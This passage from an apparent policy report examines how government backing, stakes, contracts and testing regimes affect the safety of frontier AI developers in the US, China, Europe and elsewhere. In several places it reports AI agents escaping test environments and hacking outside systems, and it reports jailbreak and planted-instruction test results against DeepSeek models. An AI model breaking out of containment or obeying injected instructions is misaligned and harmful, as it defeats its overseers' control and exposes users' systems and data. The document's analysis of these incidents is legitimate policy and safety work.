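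The role of local inspectors and their bosses is fairly specific to Chinese mines and factories, and a national AI regulator would work differently. But the study's main mechanism requires only that inspectors expect trouble from above for being strict with a favoured firm, which could happen wherever a government has publicly tied its prestige to a developer. Connected firms lost their protection when a death exposed them. Harm from an AI developer is harder to trace, so a favoured one might keep its protection for longer. The promotion rules would be difficult to copy for AI because they depended on an outcome that officials could count.

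### Nuclear plants sold to independent operators

Since the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities have sold about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that weren't. Safety improved after the sales, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it to save money. The reactors that were sold also generated more electricity.

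Hausman suggests a reason in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014). A reactor that sells its power at market prices earns money only while it runs, so its managers want to avoid incidents that would shut it down. A price-regulated utility loses less from a shutdown because regulators often let it recover its costs from customers. This somewhat resembles a soft budget constraint, though customers rather than taxpayers cover the losses.

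This comparison does not test state ownership, since most of the sellers were private companies. Hausman also points out that unsafe events at reactors are rare, which makes the estimates imprecise. A fair reading is that safety was no worse after the sales, and probably better. Disasters on the scale of Chernobyl are far too rare for any such comparison to show whether their probability changed.

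The result depends heavily on two features of nuclear power. The same federal regulator watched every reactor before and after the sales, and a serious fault stops the plant and its income. An AI developer whose model gives dangerous advice can usually keep selling access while it works on a fix. Market pressure would favour safety in AI to the same degree only if an incident reliably forced the developer to take the model offline.

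The state also limits what nuclear firms must pay for an accident, through the Price-Anderson Act's cap on the industry's liability. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) put the coverage the Act then required at about $660 million, and a major accident could cost many times that. Like a liability waiver, the cap lowers the operator's own loss from an accident. But it applies to all American reactors, so comparing those that were for sale with the rest can't show whether it makes operators less careful. This missing evidence matters for AI because a liability cap is the form of state backing that bears most directly on accidents.

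Evidence on scrutiny is more encouraging. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of US reactor licensing, found that reactors with longer reviews before receiving an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events, even after many controls. States that took part in licensing seem to have slowed it, so some of the delay came from governments other than the one issuing the licence. The study can't rule out that regulators spent their time differently on plants that would have been safer anyway. The reviews also lasted years and the reactors ran for decades, so it is hard to say what a few extra weeks of review would achieve for an AI model that its maker replaces within months.

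## How governments back frontier AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Frontier developers are too few and too new for statistical comparisons like those, so the evidence about them comes from about two years of deals, court filings and public statements. So far governments have put a lot of money into the chips and data centres that developers depend on, and much less into the developers themselves.

### American shares, from Intel to OpenAI

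In August 2025 the US government agreed to take just under 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with federal grants it had already awarded Intel, mostly under the CHIPS Act of 2022, so Congress did not have to approve new spending. The government also dropped conditions on money it had paid Intel earlier, including its right to reclaim some of that money. Under the terms Intel announced, the government has no board seat and no special right to information, and it votes with the board on most questions.

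Sebastian Mallaby said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast in the summer of 2026 that Intel's share price had since risen almost 400%. He also cited a New York Times report that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had phoned the heads of other technology companies to ask them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Mallaby's colleague Jonathan Hillman had by then counted 30 federal deals involving shares or rights to buy them, together worth $26.7 billion. No single law authorises these holdings, and the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over the Intel stake argue that Congress has to authorise them.

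In June 2026, President Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take shares, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Later that month, he presented the idea as a way for ordinary Americans to profit from AI, Hale reported in *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026). On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake and had suggested that its American rivals do the same. The shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, and the plan would probably need an act of Congress.

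Senator Bernie Sanders wants far more. He has proposed a one-time tax of 50% on large AI companies, which they would pay in shares.

| | Intel, 2025 | OpenAI's idea, 2026 | Sanders's proposal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | Just under 10% | 5% of each leading developer | 50% of each large AI company |
| What the government pays | $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded | Nothing | Nothing |
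| Government's voice | No board seat, and it mostly votes with the board | Not public | Voting shares and board seats |

A source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The government does not appear to have reached a stake deal with any developer since. On November 1, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in a conservative magazine that opposes the idea, still described the stakes as something Trump was considering.

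Hillman thinks a government stake makes most sense where an industry matters strategically and private investors won't fund it. OpenAI matters strategically but has little trouble raising private money, and Hillman has described the company's offer as closer to political insurance than to industrial policy.

Washington's direct payments to developers have been small by comparison. In mid-2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. $200 million is about 0.02% of OpenAI's 2026 valuation. The Energy Department has also lent $1 billion towards restarting a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy for its data centres.

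### China: backed or merely favoured

China set up its national AI fund in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Part of that came from a state chip fund that had raised 344 billion yuan the year before, nearly six times as much. Chips are clearly the priority, and most of the other state support has also favoured domestic chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that ran on Chinese chips. Reuters reported the same month that Beijing had told data centres with state funding to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them.

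State backing can mean that a firm has taken state money or that it gains from state rules. The model developer Zhipu is state-backed in the first, stricter sense, since investment firms belonging to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into it in March 2025. DeepSeek also took state money in its 2026 funding round.

Government policy mostly favours Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips. Huawei says its employees own it, although outside researchers have questioned how much control they have. In 2022 it reported about 6.5 billion yuan in government grants, equal to about 4% of its research spending. The ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres is probably worth more, since it brings Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The same policy both helps and hurts developers such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which get cheaper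 electricity but for chips that use more of it.

China has several competing developers rather than a single champion, and the state has bought small stakes in some of them. Outsiders know little about the terms. A city's investment firm, for example, may have promised Zhipu only money, or much more support.

### Europe, the Gulf and South Korea

Mistral, the French developer, is the nearest thing Europe has to a national champion. President Macron has urged people to download its chatbot instead of ChatGPT, the French armed forces have signed an agreement to use its models, and the state investment bank, Bpifrance, owns a small share. But most of the €1.7 billion Mistral raised in its September 2025 funding round was private, with €1.3 billion coming from ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

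The European Union has mostly chosen to pay for computing power that many firms can use. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A shared data centre lowers costs for every European developer, so it resembles the equal subsidy in Jensen and colleagues' race model. In that model, an equal subsidy can raise or lower safety.

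Gulf governments hold stakes in leading American developers through state-backed funds. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025. These holdings carry little formal control. But in a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that such investors could still gain soft power, because a company that hopes for their money in the next round becomes reluctant to offend them. A US government stake might have the same effect.

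In August 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams to compete to build national AI models. It gave them computing power and data, and planned to drop the weakest at intervals until two remained. Naver, the country's largest internet company, was eliminated in the first cut in January 2026, partly because its model reused components that Alibaba had trained. The contest stops any one firm from counting on support, at least until the last round, but it also gives each team a deadline every few months, and such frequent deadlines seem likely to discourage careful development.

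### What governments ask for in return

The conditions that a government attaches to its money are a fairly good guide to what it wants.

| Backing | Main condition |
|---|---|
| US stake in Intel | The government can buy more shares cheaply if Intel gives up control of its factories |
| US defence contracts | From January 2026, the military may put the model to any lawful use |
| Cheap electricity in China | The data centre runs on Chinese chips |
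| South Korea's model contest | The team trains its own model and keeps up with the others |

These conditions are mostly meant to keep industry at home. None concerns safety, and the American one on defence contracts removes limits that a developer might have set. Governments may still regulate safety separately, as the EU does for any model sold there.

Governments do earmark some money for safety, but the sums are small and go mostly to researchers. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, launched a £15 million programme in July 2025 to fund work on keeping AI systems under human control. That is about a tenth of the largest sum that the US Defense Department offered a single developer. No government seems to have offered frontier developers an earmarked grant large enough to matter to them, so Tsoy's result that such grants raise safety spending remains largely untested on these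 companies.

### Can a shareholder regulate its own firm?

Government stakes in AI developers raise concerns about conflicts of interest. A government that owns part of a developer loses money if officials hold back a model for another month of testing, and the delay embarrasses whoever arranged the deal. Mallaby thinks a government might help a firm it partly owns even when that harms the national interest.

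A small equity stake adds less to the US government's financial interest in a developer than it might seem, because the government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. If a developer earns $100 in profit and pays the full rate, the Treasury gets $21. A 5% stake entitles the government to about $4 of the remaining $79, raising its share of the profits by roughly a fifth. A 50% stake adds $39.50, nearly tripling its share.

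A stake in one firm mainly changes the government's attitude to that firm's rivals. If OpenAI is delayed by a month and a competitor picks up the sales, tax receipts barely change, but any shares the government held in OpenAI would lose value. The government would therefore have a reason to be more lenient with OpenAI than with its competitors. OpenAI's suggestion that every leading developer give up a 5% stake would remove this bias, but not the government's interest in light rules for the whole industry.

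Equal government stakes in every developer might help safety, because an owner with the same share of each doesn't care which one wins. With half the votes in each company, as Sanders proposes, the government could tell all of them to run an extra month of tests, and none would lose ground to another. This is probably the best safety argument for large public stakes, although Sanders makes his case on inequality. But foreign rivals would keep going, and a law could require the same month of testing without the government owning any shares.

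The general reply to the conflict-of-interest worry is that ownership gives the public a voice and information. Shareholders can vote and directors can see internal documents, while a regulator often has to ask for them. China offers some evidence that even a tiny stake can give the state a voice. Since 2021 a state investor has owned 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and has chosen one of its three directors. Observers generally see this as a way to supervise content, so the case shows that a state can influence a technology company through a stake, but not that it would do so for safety.

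The Intel deal counts against the reply, because Washington accepted a financial stake with neither a board seat nor information rights. Lutnick's phone calls also suggest that an official can quickly start promoting a company his government partly owns. But nobody has had to approve Intel's chips as safe, so the case is evidence about favouritism in purchasing, not about lenient regulation.

Washington has also shown that it can restrain developers without owning them. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order to keep them from foreign nationals, and days later OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) noted that the offer of shares could help OpenAI's relations with an administration that was regulating AI more actively. The timing raises a conflict-of-interest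 concern, because OpenAI was discussing a gift worth tens of billions of dollars with a government that was deciding how widely it could release its newest product. Both restrictions came before the government held any stake, so they provide a baseline. If the government took shares in one developer and then delayed that developer's releases less often or for less time, that would be the first real evidence of such a conflict.

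Hillman suggests a fund whose managers are somewhat insulated from politics, though he adds that this may be too much to ask. Insulation would reduce the conflict, but managers who cannot talk to ministers can't pass on what they learn about a developer's safety, so the government would also lose most of its voice.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest record of how a government treats a developer's own safety limits comes from a contract dispute. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which uses the Defense Department's new name.

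American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude or switch off a deployed model. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, partly because it believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake would be so grave.

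On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would label it a "supply chain risk", a category Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as indispensable to the military and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked.

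The government's later conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, a senior defence official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new model.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws, and it got opposite answers.

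| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential |
| Danger from Claude | No greater than from any other AI model whose workings are opaque | Anthropic's restrictions could make military operations fail |

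The Washington judges had some factual support for their ruling. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they noted Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and pointed out that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version.

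The ruling in Washington leaves one of the two labels in force, and that label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company puts its losses from that label in the billions. Lin's ruling struck down the other label and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar pro-executive rulings three times since 2018.

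The Pentagon made threats, but it has a reasonable case. An elected government, not a software supplier, decides how its army fights, and Lin herself wrote that the department was free to buy from someone else. The dispute was also about what customers may do with a model, and nobody asked Anthropic to test Claude less.

Even so, this is the best available evidence on whether a government customer will respect a developer's judgement about what its model can safely do, and it is discouraging. The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the sanctions threatened to cost Anthropic several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. Washington's leverage therefore came far more from its power over other companies than from its own spending. A champion that depended on government contracts would have been in a weaker position to refuse.

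Rivals have presumably noticed the dispute. Anthropic has argued that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If so, competition for government favour would push developers to drop their limits. Refusing did not ruin Anthropic, however. The government's lawyers pointed out that its valuation had risen, though Judge Lin replied that her earlier order had kept the sanctions from taking effect. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

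This case supports few general conclusions. It involved one administration and one company, and personal and political hostility shaped the dispute throughout, so another government might have behaved quite differently. No American developer has yet sold shares to the federal government, so there is no before and after to compare, and developers do not publish their safety effort in a form that would allow a comparison. Their models also became far more capable over the same two years, which could have changed both their caution and the government's whether or not public money was involved.

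### Does anyone expect a rescue?

Fannie Mae's history suggests that a developer can take more risk if its lenders believe the government would step in, even without a written guarantee.

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said at a Wall Street Journal event that a government "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance chips and let a company borrow more against them. For example, if a developer wanted $10 billion of chips, lenders might put up $6 billion without a government guarantee and $9 billion with one. The guarantee would reduce the developer's own money at risk from $4 billion to $1 billion.

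Friar withdrew the word within hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the company did not have or want guarantees for its data centres. But in October OpenAI had asked the White House for tax credits for AI data centres, and for grants, loans or loan guarantees for the manufacturers that supply them. Altman had also come close to defining an implicit guarantee when he said in an interview that once something becomes big enough, the federal government ends up as its insurer of last resort, whether or not anyone has written that down.

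David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout because the country had at least five major developers and others would replace any that failed. Mallaby made much the same argument about OpenAI in 2026. The argument is good when one company fails because of its own mistakes, but weaker if investors stop funding all of them at once. In 2008 Washington rescued several banks because they were failing together, and it ended up owning about 60% of General Motors.

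That kind of shared trouble looked more plausible by autumn 2026. AI-related shares fell sharply in early November, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Later that month, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks across the financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread.

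Investors may still expect a rescue despite the share falls, because a rescue usually saves lenders and leaves shareholders with little. The interest rates lenders charge would be better evidence. The Bank's warning is another reason to look at lending, since the largest cloud companies alone were on course to sell more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Those companies are rich enough to borrow without anyone expecting a bailout. Developers have raised most of their money by selling shares, which limits how much a rescue could be worth to them.

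The government may still take an interest in a developer's survival because of its creditors. A data centre built for one tenant is worth much less if that tenant goes bankrupt, and the banks and funds that lent against it would be the first to ask for help. Something similar has already happened in China's chip industry. Tsinghua Unigroup, in which a state university held a controlling stake, defaulted on its bonds in 2020. State-backed investors took it over and its factories kept running, but creditors had to wait for repayment and the old owners lost their stakes.

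A government stake would strengthen the expectation of a rescue, and Mallaby suspects that this is why OpenAI offered one. He thinks the company needs the help and estimates that it had secured only about a third of the $122 billion it announced in its last funding round. His co-host, Rebecca Patterson, thought OpenAI had plenty of access to capital. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, which would require them to publish their accounts. Comparing the interest they pay with what lenders charge other companies that lose as much money would be the first decent test of whether Mallaby or Patterson is right.

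## Testing and approval of AI models under national rivalry

State backing may make a developer more or less careful, but either effect matters less if someone outside the company can examine a model and block its release. Regulators do this for airliners by granting or refusing a type certificate. No government issues anything similar for frontier AI models. Several governments now test these models, but their powers to act when a model does badly differ considerably.

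### Who tests frontier models

In the United States, testing is mostly the job of a small division of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff test new models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISSI cannot require a test or block a release.

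The US center for AI safety is short of money and leadership. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

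In June 2026 President Trump added a second kind of testing with Executive Order 14409. National security agencies are to build a classified benchmark of how well a model can attack computer systems. If a model crosses the threshold, a participating developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

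There are decent reasons to keep hacking tests secret, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models on the answers. But the administration has withheld more than the tests. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House had still not published the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August. It later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the NSA's threshold is strict, whereas the rules for aircraft wings are public.

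Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with developers and has no legal power over them. It has more money than CAISI, which is partly why developers benefit more from working with it. In late 2024 the two bodies jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model. Since August 2, 2026, however, the Commission has been able to test models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported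 in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under the technical standard for these assessments, the company should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subverting state power to discrimination and breach of copyright. Human reviewers must find at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. A model that was very good at breaking into computers could pass, because the standard deals almost entirely with what a model says rather than what it can do. Companies do not have to file models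 that they use only internally or offer only abroad.

| Body | What it can demand | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, United States | Nothing, since developers volunteer | No |
| National Security Agency, United States | Nothing, since developers volunteer | No |
| AI Security Institute, Britain | Nothing, since developers volunteer | No |
| AI Office, European Union | Documents and access to the model | Not beforehand, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later |
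| Cyberspace Administration, China | A security assessment before launch | Yes, for services to the Chinese public |

The American rows understate Washington's influence. The government's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 showed that it can hold back a model, but it does so case by case. Because there is no published test, developers cannot be sure what would secure a model's release, and the public has no standard for judging whether officials were too lenient.

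### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The executives were Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

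webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models commits itself to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems they were not meant to enter.
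2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The accord has no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". It also sets no limit on the speed of development, although some of the company heads had suggested slowing down. In Gan's race model, an accord of this kind doesn't change the pace of the race.

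The accord shares a weakness that the 737 MAX exposed. Boeing's authorised representatives knew about the test pilot's slow response to MCAS but did not tell the FAA. Under the accord, a company's staff run the controls, more of its staff check them, the outside auditor works for the company, and all of them report to its directors. No regulator is part of this chain. ABC News noted that the Trump administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If that is accurate, OpenAI already had people to raise the alarm.

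The accord may still do some good. A director who has received a written audit report will find it harder to claim ignorance after an accident, and a company that publicly promises audits and skips them could face claims that it misled customers or investors. All the leading American developers have made the same promise, so none of them should fall far behind the others by keeping it.

The regular meetings could matter more than the audits, because in the race models a common pace lowers the risk far more than extra safety work at full speed. However, competitors who agreed to delay their releases might be breaking competition law. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a set of proposals for Congress, OpenAI asked for legal certainty so that developers could work together on safety.

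Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, treated it more as settling the matter. Amodei also framed it in terms of rivalry, saying that "we can win safely" if the companies and the president did this right, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

### What Congress did not pass

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate that same day to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, which blocked the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single objection defeats such a request, so the outcome is little indication of how many senators would have voted for the bill.

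A bipartisan group of senators had been drafting a stronger bill that would have imposed a duty of care on developers, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof of those steps. The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The power to block models would have been the nearest American equivalent of refusing a type certificate. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether the senators would introduce a bill before the November election.

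OpenAI's own proposal would have Congress require CAISSI to test the most capable models before release and recommend improvements, but not approve or block them. Each test would have a legal deadline. If CAISSI missed it because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Under type certification, by contrast, an aircraft stays on the ground until the regulator has finished examining it. With $10 million a year and no permanent director, CAISSI would probably miss deadlines often. OpenAI does ask Congress to build up the center's funding and expertise before the tests become mandatory, and the proposal depends almost entirely on Congress doing so.

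Oversight has been moving closer to the president. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring it more attention and money. Trump also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The White House says that Trump will ensure continued American leadership in the technology. If the government later took shares in developers, the people receiving the test results would work for the president whose administration had bought the shares.

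### Testing a rival's champion

In September 2025 the American center published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. Its staff downloaded the models, ran them on the center's own computers and compared them with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model generally did better, most clearly on software and cybersecurity tasks.

The safety results were worse for DeepSeek. When staff used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

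Such tests have a serious security purpose. A bank or ministry that builds an agent on a model that obeys planted instructions could lose its data to anyone who emails the agent. Programmers in many countries had downloaded DeepSeek's models, and the company's app stores its users' data in China. The results are probably sound, since researchers at Cisco, an American network company, had reported in January 2025 that all 50 harmful prompts they tried on an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded.

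The commercial reason was just as visible. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the report as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. When his department renamed the center in June 2025, it asked the center to evaluate "adversary" AI systems and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The center was therefore expected both to examine models and to advocate for the firms that make some of them. The FAA similarly once had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it. Congress removed the duty to promote in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people.

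Even accurate tests can serve national competition, depending on which results officials choose to publish. The center published its comparison with DeepSeek under its own name, but the public learned the results of its tests on unreleased American models mostly from the developers' documents. A foreign buyer could read about DeepSeek's failures in a government report, but had to rely largely on OpenAI's own documents for information about OpenAI's models.

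Both governments also test models for political content. The DeepSeek evaluation measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and China's filing standard checks answers against "core socialist values". A 2025 order bars US agencies from using models with ideological biases, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Buyers may want these results, but political tests have little to do with accidents and make it easier for each side to dismiss the other's tests as propaganda.

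China's approvals may have become a bargaining tool as well. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had delayed AI features that Apple planned to offer on Chinese iPhones using Alibaba's models, and it linked the delay to the trade war with Washington. Similarly, Chinese regulators reportedly withheld paperwork from Airbus while Comac waited for European approval of the C919. In both cases the regulator could cite ordinary review as the reason, and outsiders could not tell how much of the delay it explained.

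OpenAI has proposed a rule that would again mix the two motives by barring federal agencies from using frontier models that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. This would reward testing directly, but it would also shut out most foreign developers unless they could get a recognised evaluation on the same terms as American ones.

### Europe's powers over American developers

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web wrote in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) that the Commission had reportedly asked the companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models.

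The case may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts the incidents beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, Europe has its strongest powers over finished models and almost none over the stage when these accidents happened. Aviation law avoids this gap by requiring manufacturers to get a permit even to fly a prototype, because a crash could hurt people on the ground.

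American officials objected to Europe's rules long before there was a case. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and said the administration would not accept foreign governments increasing pressure on American technology companies. In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies in response to the EU's digital rules, and named Mistral among the possible targets. That threat concerned other laws, mainly those covering large online platforms, but it showed that regulating foreign companies can expose a country's own champion to retaliation. A government with no AI company abroad has less to lose by enforcing its rules.

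A European regulator could favour Mistral. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, the kind that Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha were building. They proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Mistral's advisers included a former French digital minister. In July 2025, Mistral and Airbus were among more than 40 European companies that asked the European Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years.

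The Commission nevertheless brought the rules for general-purpose models into force on schedule that August, although it later proposed delaying other parts. The rules also apply to Mistral, but most of the models they cover are American because most of the largest models are. The reported investigations concern incidents that the companies themselves disclosed, and there is little sign so far that the Commission opened them to protect Mistral. Its motives would be easier to judge from how it responded if one of Mistral's agents broke out of a test.

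A fine of 3% is also a limited deterrent. A developer with $40 billion of worldwide revenue could owe at most $1.2 billion, and it could accept the fine if it expected a month's lead over its rivals to be worth more. Restricting a model's access to Europe is a stronger threat, but it also hurts European customers, and developers know this. Meta withheld a version of its Llama model from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation.

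### Certifying countries instead of models

Governments could avoid some of these quarrels if they trusted one another's oversight, as aviation regulators usually do when they validate one another's certificates. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, proposes that states build this trust by founding an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies or models. To be certified, a country would have to show that its oversight of its developers meets an agreed minimum standard.

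The model for international oversight of AI testing is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency created under a 1944 convention. ICAO sets minimum standards and audits how well each country supervises its own aviation, but it can't ground an airline. Governments enforce the standards by limiting access to their markets. In January 2014, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded India's safety rating because its regulator fell short of ICAO standards, partly because it had too few qualified inspectors. Indian airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but not add new ones. India hired more inspectors, and the FAA restored its rating in April 2015.

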